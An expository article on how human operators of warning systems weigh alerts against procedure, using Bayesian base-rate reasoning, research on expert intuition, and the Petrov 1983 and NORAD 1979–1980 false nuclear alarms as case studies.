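# Expert judgement and departures from procedure by operators of warning systems

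## Warning systems, alert procedures and what operators know beyond them

A warning system is a set of sensors and software that turns data into an alert that a person must act on. Examples include satellites that watch for missile launches, collision alarms in airliners, alarm panels in nuclear power plants and bedside monitors in hospitals. Most have an alert procedure, which is a written rule, checklist or standing order that sets out how the organisation wants operators to respond to an alert. Operators usually follow the procedure, but sometimes they depart from it. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a satellite warning of American missiles as false.

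A departure is any action other than the prescribed one. The operator may ignore the alert, delay the response, reorder its steps, add to it, reverse it, or act without a required approval. An override is a departure in which the operator rejects the system's output through a channel the system provides, such as a button that cancels a recommendation. Whether a departure helps depends on what the operator knows about the particular alert that the procedure's designers could not have known, and on how reliable that knowledge is.

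### From sensor to prescribed response

Warning systems all work in much the same way. A sensor measures heat, a radar echo or blood pressure. Software reduces the measurements to a score and compares it with a threshold that designers set in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the system issues an alert and the operator carries out the prescribed response. A simple alert is either on or off, so it does not show how far the score passed the threshold or what the underlying data looked like, though operators can sometimes call up those data.

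Setting a warning threshold means choosing between kinds of error. Jones describes this choice for car collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. A lower threshold warns the driver earlier, leaving more time to react, but more of the warnings are unnecessary, because the sensor erred or the hazard went away by itself.

Designers write the response down in advance partly because operators have so little time. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, the psychologist Gary Klein (1995) reports that the urban fire commanders he studied made about 80% of their decisions in under a minute. Nobody can work out a response to a reactor fault from first principles in a minute, but the people who write the procedure may have months.

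Another reason is that people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions, which makes their judgements less accurate. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, even though they only applied each clinician's own weights the same way every time.

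Written procedures also let an organisation hold people to account, though the records can mislead. Supervisors in aircraft maintenance take a mechanic's signature as proof that the mechanic followed the procedure. The safety researcher Dekker (2003) points out in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that, to the mechanics, the same signature means they got the job done despite missing tools and too little time.

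### How often an alert is true

Each check of the data ends in one of four ways: a true alert, a false alarm (an alert with no real event behind it), a miss (a real event without an alert), or a correct silence. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are true. It depends on the base rate *p*, which is the share of checks on which a real event is present; on the detection rate *d*, the share of real events that set off an alert; and on the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of checks without an event that set one off anyway:

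PPV = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

If a system has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a real event, a million checks would give the following results.

| | Real event | No real event |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 true alerts | 9,999 false alarms |
| No alert | 1 miss | 989,901 correct silences |

Of 10,098 alerts, 99 are true, just under 1%. The result surprises people because they read the false-alarm rate as a share of alerts, when it is a share of the many uneventful checks. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same conclusion about cars, finding that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alerts because collisions are rare. To make half the alerts true in this example, engineers would have to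 cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold. If they did so only by raising the alert threshold, the system would miss more real events.

Operators can also look for corroboration, meaning evidence about the event from a source that does not share the alerting sensor's faults. If a separate sensor of the same quality also raises an alert, the probability of a real event rises from 1% to about 50%, and a third agreeing sensor raises it to about 99%. If the second sensor does not raise an alert, the probability returns to one in 10,000, its level before any alert. These figures assume that the sensors err independently. If two sensors err under the same conditions, their agreement adds little evidence.

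Operators notice a low positive predictive value even when nobody gives them the number, and after many false alerts they respond more slowly or less often. This is the cry-wolf effect, a term that *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* takes from Breznitz's 1983 work. The paper also cites a finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only while false alarms stay fairly infrequent. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Kahneman and Klein connect it with evidence that operators grow more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

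### When a doubtful alert is still worth following

An alert that is probably false may still deserve a response. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, C_M the cost of ignoring a true alert, and P the probability that the alert at hand is true. On average, acting costs (1 − P) × C_F and ignoring costs P × C_M. The operator should therefore follow the alert when

P > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

When about 1% of alerts are true, responding is worthwhile only if ignoring a true alert does at least roughly 100 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Office fire alarms easily meet this condition because an evacuation wastes half an hour, while a real fire can kill. People should therefore leave the building even if the alarm is nearly always false. Where a mistaken response would be a disaster, such as firing on an aircraft that may be an airliner, its harm can approach or exceed that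 of ignoring a true alert. The probability that the alert is true must then be about a half or more before acting makes sense.

The rule simplifies the operator's situation. It allows only two choices, whereas an operator can often spend some time looking for corroboration, although each minute of delay adds to the harm if the event is real. It also assumes that someone can measure the harm from each wrong choice on a single scale. Still, it is a fair description of a sound alert procedure, in which the calculation is done once, in advance, for the average alert. An operator facing a particular alert may know things that move P well away from the average.

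Such knowledge comes in three kinds, each relevant to a different term of the formula. Knowledge of the threat, or what a real event looks like, is relevant to *d*. If only 5% of real events would produce the pattern on the screen, while false alarms produce it as often as before, the chance that the alert is true falls from about one in 100 to one in 2,000.

Knowing how the system fails helps an operator estimate *f*. An operator who has learned that a radar gives false alarms on half of all checks in heavy rain can estimate that an alert in such rain has about a one in 5,000 chance of being true. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee reserve "false alarm" for a random activation that the driver cannot interpret. They call an alarm unnecessary when the situation meets the algorithm's test for a hazard but the driver judges it harmless. Whether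 someone can interpret an alarm surely depends on the person, since an activation that looks random to a newcomer may have an obvious cause to someone who knows the sensor.

Knowledge of the wider situation affects the estimate of the base rate, *p*, and can make an alert either more or less credible. If circumstances have raised *p* from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the same alert from the same equipment is as likely to be true as false.

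### Tacit expertise

Operators rarely do any of this arithmetic. Much of what they bring to an alert is tacit expertise, a skill in judging situations that comes from practice and that they cannot fully put into rules. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), gives the fuller argument. It begins with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how, and who may even hold a wrong theory of it. Polanyi distinguishes attending to something from relying on it to attend to something else. A doctor attends to the disease and relies on dozens of small signs, many of which the doctor could not list. Medical students can learn the symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they have practised at the bedside. Even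 the best instruction leaves a gap that students must close by their own effort.

Any alert procedure has the same gap. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), the original study of the fire commanders, gives an example from firefighting. The rule that a commander should pull firefighters out when they are in danger is sensible, but it does not help a commander who cannot tell when they are in danger.

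Some tacit expertise, though, is knowledge that nobody has written down yet, and it can be examined. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not explain how. Interviewers took them through particular incidents and identified a set of cues they had been using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers built a training programme on the results.

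Klein's account of how experts use such knowledge is the recognition-primed decision model. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders with 23 years' experience on average, asked each about a difficult incident, and probed 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. The researchers had expected commanders to narrow the field to two options and compare them. At only 16 of the 156 points did a commander report weighing one option against another. In over 80% of cases the sequence ran roughly like this:

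1. The commander recognises the scene as an example of a familiar type. With the type come the cues that matter, the goals that are realistic, an expectation of what will happen next and a typical action.
2. The commander watches whether events match the expectation. If they do not, the commander looks for another account of the situation that fits the new evidence.
3. If there is time, the commander runs the typical action through in imagination.
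4. If it works, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander repairs it, and if no repair will do, turns to the next most typical action and tries that one in imagination.

A fire in a plastics factory shows the second step. The commander had hoses trained on the source of the smoke and expected it to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the seat of the fire. The smoke stayed dark. Firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy; the commander went up, agreed, ordered everyone off and concluded that a larger fire was burning underneath. A car crash shows the third step and also a departure from procedure. The standard procedure was to free the driver by cutting the metal with a hydraulic tool. The commander saw that the roof supports had already snapped, imagined pushing the roof aside and lifting the driver out, mentally rehearsed the lift at least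 once more, and then carried it out successfully.

Klein and colleagues offer these commanders' retrospective accounts of their own incidents as a source of hypotheses, not as firm proof. The study also does not establish that recognition led to better decisions than the standard procedure would have. It does clearly illustrate the limits of expertise. When an oil tank ruptured and burned at a pumping station, fire chiefs from six small towns had never seen anything like it. They deliberated for two days, comparing options much as the textbooks recommend, and made almost no progress until they brought in consultants who had fought such fires.

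Klein recalls that the commanders he interviewed insisted they never made decisions and simply followed procedures. Experts may therefore be unreliable in reporting their own use of judgement, which matters for anyone who wants to count departures from procedure.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement failed, and Klein on experts whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree in their joint paper but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition and argue that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, so that what a person can observe has a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A veteran fire commander's unease about a floor therefore deserves more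 trust than a veteran trader's feeling about a stock, because a burning building provides regular cues and the price of a single share does not.

Confidence is no substitute for either condition. People cannot tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill, and Kahneman and Klein note that evidence that is both flimsy and repetitive tends to make people overconfident. Skill at one task also does not necessarily carry over to a related one. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting fraud. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

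Kahneman and Klein also give some reason to favour the system's output by default. In a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, the mechanical method did better in 63 and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein interpret this as a result about noisy environments with weak cues, where consistency matters most. They add that algorithms suit settings in which conditions are unlikely to change. Many warning systems must work in settings where conditions do change.

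In warning systems, the two conditions allow an operator who has never met a real event to become an expert in how the system fails. The rarer the event, the less chance an operator has to learn what it looks like. The staff of a missile-warning centre may serve whole careers without seeing an attack, so their knowledge of the threat comes from briefings and exercises. False alarms, however, are common and often have recurring causes, and many resolve within minutes, when no missile lands or a technician finds the broken sensor.

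Operators develop this expertise only if somebody traces each false alarm to its cause and tells them what it was. Otherwise they learn only that alerts are usually false (the cry-wolf effect). Applying that lesson takes no skill, since in the worked example a person who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. Familiarity with faults also makes real warnings easier to explain away. Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause, but in some cases the decision maker had all the necessary information and explained away each cue in turn. An operator who recognises a known fault has good evidence that the alarm is false, but an alert that doesn't match one could be a rare event or a new fault, and nobody on the shift will have seen either before.

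### Two ways to fail

Dekker contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the best-thought-out way to do a job, applying it takes little more than matching a situation to a rule, and safety comes from compliance. In the second, a procedure is a resource that cannot specify every circumstance to which it applies, so using it well takes skill, and safety comes from people who can judge when and how to adapt it. Commercial aviation is the usual evidence for the compliance view. Dekker accepts that standardisation has helped there, but objects that this view makes no allowance for unexpected situations.

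An operator facing a surprise can fail by following a rule that no longer fits, or by adapting the rule without knowing enough about the circumstances or the effects of the change. As an example of the first, Dekker cites the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, where the firefighters who died were those who obeyed the standing instruction to carry their tools everywhere. The fire-ground study includes a near miss of the second kind. A woman was hanging face down from the supports of a motorway sign, and the commander rightly judged that the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, would endanger her and his crew. He improvised with a belt made for firefighters in heavy coats, but she slipped through it and survived because a ladder crew happened to be underneath to catch her. He realised only later that a plain rope would have worked.

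After the event, critics can blame operators for rigidity if they followed procedure or for disobedience if they departed from it. Managers do not solve this problem by pressing harder for compliance. Operators then demand stronger evidence before they adapt, and because gathering it takes time, more of them adapt too late or not at all. In terms of the cost rule, the threat of punishment adds a private cost to departing from procedure, whether or not the alert is true. Giving operators leeway without training leads to more failed adaptations. It can also hide them, because a shortcut that ends well becomes the new norm and the starting point for the next shortcut.

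It is much harder to say how often each failure occurs. A study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that, in relative terms, about as many deviations precede safe outcomes as precede accidents, so a tally drawn only from accidents cannot show that deviating is dangerous. He is right, but the same objection applies to the evidence for his own side. Mann Gulch is one fire, chosen because following the rule proved fatal there, so it cannot show how many crews the same rule has served well.

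## False missile alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Petrov was certainly right that the alarm was false. It is much less clear that he broke a rule, or that a nuclear war would have followed if he had kept quiet, though most retellings say the officer prevented a war by breaking the rules. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Much of what people believe about that night comes from Petrov himself, who described it to journalists many years later.

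### The Oko alarm

In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was a duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that ran the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), had been in development since the early 1970s, but the military had accepted it for service only nine months earlier. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union wanted the system because its ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, which left leaders at most 15 minutes to respond. A satellite that detected a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch might give them about 30 minutes.

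The satellites followed long elliptical orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields. Forden and colleagues count nine satellites, while Podvig, in a later paper, gives seven in operation at the time. They viewed the fields at a grazing angle, through a great depth of air. The designers chose this angle because the air would absorb sunlight reflected by clouds and the ground, so a missile's exhaust would stand out more clearly against the background.

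That night the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a major missile field, lay directly between it and the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but in this alignment, which could occur near the autumn equinox, they could act as mirrors and send a much brighter beam to the sensor. If the clouds were high, there was also less air to absorb the light. Forden and colleagues think that different clouds over Malmstrom caught the light one after another, and that the computer counted each flash as a launch. They call this a guess because it depends on the weather that night. It fits Podvig's account of the official inquiry, which reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

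Petrov described the next few minutes in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile. Alerts for a third, fourth and fifth followed, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Operators monitoring the visual picture from the satellite's sensors saw no missiles. Petrov telephoned his superiors to say the alarm was false.

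Accounts differ on how long Petrov took to decide. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives five minutes, but he told the Russian news agency TASS in an interview that he took two. Either way, he decided long before he could know whether the alarm was false. He told the BBC that he was sure only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

The equipment check found no fault because nothing had broken. The sensor had measured real light, and the software had correctly applied its rule to a situation its designers had not foreseen. A test for malfunctions could not detect this kind of error, so its clean result should not have made the alert much more credible.

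### Petrov's reasons

Over the years Petrov gave several reasons for his decision, which draw on different kinds of knowledge.

| Stated reason | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|
| A surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year | The wider situation |
| An American attack would involve far more than five missiles | The threat |
| False alarms had happened before, and the system was new | The system's faults |
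| The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed too good to be true | The system's faults |
| The visual operators saw no missiles | Corroboration |
| He did not want to be responsible for starting a world war | None (a view of the costs) |

The small number of missiles is the reason people most often give for Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds. That expectation came from doctrine, since no one had ever seen a nuclear missile attack, and it could have been wrong. Soviet planners feared a strike on the leadership, which might need few missiles, and Podvig describes the backup command posts they built to survive one. Five launches in the first few minutes could also have been the start of a larger salvo. The small number made an attack less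 likely but could not rule one out.

Petrov's reasoning about the 28 or 29 checks comes closest to tacit expertise. He told the BBC that the strength and clarity of the alert made him suspicious, because he doubted that a target could pass every check under those circumstances. An operator who knew less about the software would probably have drawn the opposite conclusion. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, reports that Petrov had helped to design and install the centre. Yet Petrov also told Shuster that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, so his knowledge of it also gave him a reason to trust the alert.

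The visual check provided only limited corroboration. Podvig describes the picture as coming from the satellite's own sensors, so it could expose a software error but might share any sensor weakness. The BBC calls the operators "satellite radar operators", and Korducki mentions a lack of telescope or radar confirmation. Ground radars could not yet have helped Petrov, because missiles launched two to five minutes earlier would still have been below their horizon. Independent corroboration would have required a second satellite looking from another direction. The Soviet Union apparently added one over the eastern Atlantic the next year, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

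Petrov also believed that his civilian education mattered. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team who had one, that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. No one can test the last claim, and the behaviour of other Soviet officers in the 1970s gives some reason to doubt it.

He also told both the BBC and Shuster that he had put the chances of a real attack at 50-50. If he remembered correctly, he told his superiors that the alarm was false when he thought it as likely as not to be real. At even odds, the decision depends entirely on which mistake would be worse, and he told Shuster that he did not want to be the one who started a third world war. His motive was understandable, but it made his report sound much more certain than he was. "Probably false, but I can't be sure"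 would have been more useful to superiors who were weighing his report against other evidence.

### What the evidence was worth

A worked example shows how much the evidence could have changed a careful observer's estimate of the chance of an attack. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after a new observation are the odds before it multiplied by a factor. That factor is the chance of making the observation if there is an attack, divided by the chance of making it if there is none. The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of Oko.

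| Observation | Chance if attack | Chance if no attack | Factor | Odds of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 in 10,000 |
| The computer reports launches | 90% | 1% | 90 | 1 in 111 |
| It reports only five missiles | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,111 |
| The visual operators see nothing | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | about 1 in 5,300 |

On these assumptions, Petrov was right by a wide margin to call the alarm false. The small number of missiles and the blank picture almost offset the alarm, but the three factors still multiply to 1.89, so an attack is nearly twice as likely at the end as it was before the siren. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the starting figure, which reflects the least technical of Petrov's reasons, his belief that the United States would not attack out of the blue.

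Odds of 1 in 10,000 per night amount to about a 3.6% chance of attack per year. Starting odds of 1 in 1,000 give final odds of about 1 in 530, and starting odds of 1 in 100 give about 1 in 53. Odds of 1 in 100 per night would make an attack more likely than not within ten weeks, which is a very pessimistic view even for 1983. But tensions were high that year. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had a reputation for fearing a surprise attack. An officer who shared that fear could have looked at the same screens and estimated a much higher chance of attack.

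Petrov's 50-50 estimate is hard to reconcile with these numbers. To reach even odds, he would have had to believe before the siren that there was about a 35% chance of an attack that night, or else start from odds of 1 in 10,000 and give the alarm a factor of about 480,000 instead of 90. A factor that large would make sense for someone who had built the system to exclude false alarms, but not for someone who already doubted its reliability. Perhaps he only meant that he did not know.

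Multiplying the factors also assumes that the observations are independent, so that one does not change the chance of another, either when there is an attack or when there is none. This is doubtful here because five exhaust plumes are harder to spot in a picture than several hundred. Once the computer had reported only five, a blank picture was weaker evidence against an attack. If it was no evidence at all, the odds stay at 1 in 1,111. The same assumption could also make an attack seem too likely. An operator who treated the second launch report as independent evidence, and multiplied by 90 again, would have reached odds of 0.81 to 1, or about a 45% chance of attack, before considering anything else. The reports probably all had the same cause, so five of them were little stronger evidence than one.

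### Whether Petrov departed from procedure

The BBC reported that Petrov decided not to report the apparent launches to his superiors, and called this a breach of his instructions. But it also reported that he telephoned army headquarters about a system malfunction. Whether he breached his instructions therefore depends on what they required him to report.

By Podvig's account, Petrov had little chance to withhold anything. The computer automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, to which Serpukhov-15 belonged. The alarm apparently then went up to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed through the same chain. In a 2000 paper, Forden and colleagues had called automatic transmission only possible. They noted that, as Petrov later told it, the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information. That would make sense only if the Staff had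 already received the alarm.

It is harder to establish whether Petrov's job included judging the alarm. Forden and colleagues say that his centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings. If so, deciding that one was false was ordinary work, and Petrov often said that he had just done his job. But an article from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, says that analysis was not part of Petrov's duties, and that the duty officer had to report an alarm to the main warning centre, which would analyse it with data from other sensors. If that is right, Petrov departed slightly from the prescribed response by adding his own judgement of the alarm.

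The article is openly hostile to Petrov's fame and cites no source for the protocol it describes, but it identifies a problem with his testimony. In some interviews he said that he had been forbidden to use information from the visual operators, while in others he said that their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide. Both statements can be true if he used the information despite the rule. He told the BBC something close to this, saying that the operators were only a support service and that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readouts. If that rule existed as he described it, relying on the operators was his clearest departure from procedure that night.

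Petrov's reprimand provides some indirect evidence that he did not clearly breach orders. He received it for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision, and he believed that the investigators had wanted to blame human error for flaws in equipment that the military had rushed into service. If so, they would have preferred to cite a clear breach of orders if they had found one. But they may have been reluctant to punish an officer for being right.

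The most plausible reading is that Petrov overrode the computer. He telephoned his superiors through the normal reporting channel and told them the alarm was false, which may have gone beyond his written duties. The claim that he kept the alarm from them is not credible.

### Whether the call was decisive

For the alarm to lead to a Soviet launch, several more things would have had to happen. Podvig sets out the chain of command and the procedure, which ran roughly as follows:

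1. The early-warning army assessed the alarm and passed it to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which passed it to the General Staff.
2. The General Staff validated it and called the political and military leaders into a conference over a secure network.
3. If the leaders agreed, they sent a preliminary command. This made it technically possible to transmit a launch order, which the system could not do in normal peacetime conditions.
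4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders then decided whether to order a launch.

The BBC described retaliation as the protocol and as almost certain in the climate of 1983, and Shuster wrote that Soviet leaders would have launched while the American missiles were still in the air. Podvig explains why this is probably wrong. Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but decided against it, because their radars gave too little time and they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, but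 that plan also required nuclear explosions before any launch.

Podvig told Korducki in 2025 that nobody would have launched anything because of that alarm. He has been less definite about what would have happened short of a launch. In a 2022 post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he wrote that higher command centres would certainly have recognised the alarm as false at some stage, but that no one knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. In his 2025 paper, he wrote only that they would probably have recognised the alarm as false.

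Two earlier Soviet alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the equipment to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data contained a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the first missiles should have landed. In March 1979 a system processed calibration data showing the path of an American missile as if the missile were real. Neither alarm set off the launch procedure. In the first case, at least, the level above the radar site corrected the error, as it might have done in 1983 if Petrov had said nothing.

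A wrong judgement by Petrov could still have had serious consequences. The preliminary command would have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending this command was not especially high, because it was not a launch order. If leaders had sent it in response to reflected sunlight, they would have removed one safeguard during a very tense autumn. Petrov's report made that mistake less likely. He also could not know how reliably the people above him would catch an error, which is why Podvig says that his decision took courage even though it probably did not save the world.

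### An alert order that one centre obeyed

A less famous Soviet incident in the mid-1970s involved a plainer departure from procedure. A technical fault caused the system to order the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, to go on combat alert. The order apparently went to about thirty centres: the central command post and those of the missile armies and divisions. Podvig, drawing on a book by Valery Yarynich, reports that only one division-level centre put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not carry it out.

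Petrov expected professional soldiers like these to obey, but nearly all of them disregarded an order that came through the proper channel. Only one centre followed the standard procedure, and it was the only one to get it wrong. Podvig adds that Soviet operators in general thought their warning systems unreliable and tended to interpret odd signals as malfunctions.

It is unclear whether this is reassuring, because Podvig does not explain how the officers knew that the order was false. They may have noticed that it had arrived with no crisis and without the messages that would normally come with it, in which case they used good judgement. Or they may have been used to faulty orders and might have ignored a genuine one too, which would be the cry-wolf effect. The roughly thirty decisions may also not have been independent, since several centres could have relied on the same telephone call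 to headquarters.

### NORAD's alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had similar failures at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command whose headquarters were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The others were the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland.

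US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms of June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of formal conference for dealing with a possible attack. In a missile display conference, the command posts evaluated any doubtful data. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, almost seven a day, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four threat assessment conferences followed, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

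NORAD's staff therefore had a lot of practice with false indications from sensors, and got the quick feedback that intuition needs. They had much less practice with computer faults, which caused the worst alarms of the period. NORAD spokesmen thought that such errors happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

#### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. A headline on documents from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had caused the alarm. The press heard that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a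 distortion. NORAD was testing software when data simulating an attack entered the live warning computers and appeared on the screens. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles would not have helped in 1979, because the simulation contained a realistic attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as having all the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres and bombers. The more an officer knew about what a real attack should look like, the more convincing the display would have been. Officers found the error by checking the raw sensor data, which showed no launches.

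By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in one phone call during the night that 250 missiles were on their way, and in a second that there were 2,200. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

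NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that almost from the start they had thought there was "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Press briefings at the time gave a similar impression, and NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reports officials' claim that the alert was not urgent enough to notify top officials. If Brzezinski's calls came that night, that claim was false. NORAD had an interest in appearing calm, so its account of its early doubts deserves some caution.

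Before the incident, NORAD asked for a separate computer for testing, but was turned down for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million.

#### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched at the United States from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. SAC's screen then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and some time later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles launched from submarines.

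Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes of the first indication all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The officers gave three grounds:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers on the displays followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The first ground for judging an alarm false is corroboration, which Petrov had only in a weak form. SAC and the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and from a radar that watched for submarine missiles, as well as NORAD's processed results. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so sunlight that caused a false detection by a satellite would not cause one by a radar. The second ground is knowledge of the threat, and the third is knowledge of the system. Command posts with the same data should have shown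 the same attack, so disagreement between them pointed to a fault somewhere between NORAD and the command posts.

NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip in the communications equipment randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's screens did not show what it was sending, so its officers could not see the attack they were reporting to everyone else. On 6 June 1980, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the error. The false attack appeared again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. GAO's list of threat assessment conferences includes this alarm, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, states that officers kept the response below that level.

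### Prescribed checks and the officers' own judgement

The American officers could reach the right answer without breaking any rules. Their procedures required them to evaluate an alert before reacting fully to it, but left much of the evaluation to them.

| Action | Basis |
|---|---|
| Holding a display conference on doubtful data | Prescribed |
| Sending SAC's bomber crews to their aircraft at any indication of attack | Prescribed by standing order |
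| Comparing NORAD's messages with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers | Not required by SAC's standing order until after June 1980, then prescribed under most conditions |
| Deciding whether the data showed a threat | Judgement of the NORAD commander |
| Moving from a threat assessment to a missile attack conference | Prescribed once NORAD rated its assessment medium or high, but the rating was a judgement |
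| Rejecting the numbers because they fitted no real attack | Judgement of the duty officers |
| Calling a threat assessment conference to close the incident | Judgement of the Pentagon's duty officer |

On 3 June, SAC's duty controller followed his standing order and had bomber crews start their engines, even though NORAD had just told SAC's staff that it saw nothing. The order made sense because crews could shut the engines down again after a false alarm, whereas bombers caught on the ground in a real attack would have been lost. Hart and Goldwater called it a prudent step and stressed that senior leaders would have had to make many further decisions before the bombers were sent to attack. Because the procedure separated an easily reversed response from an irreversible one, an officer could follow it even if he doubted the alert.

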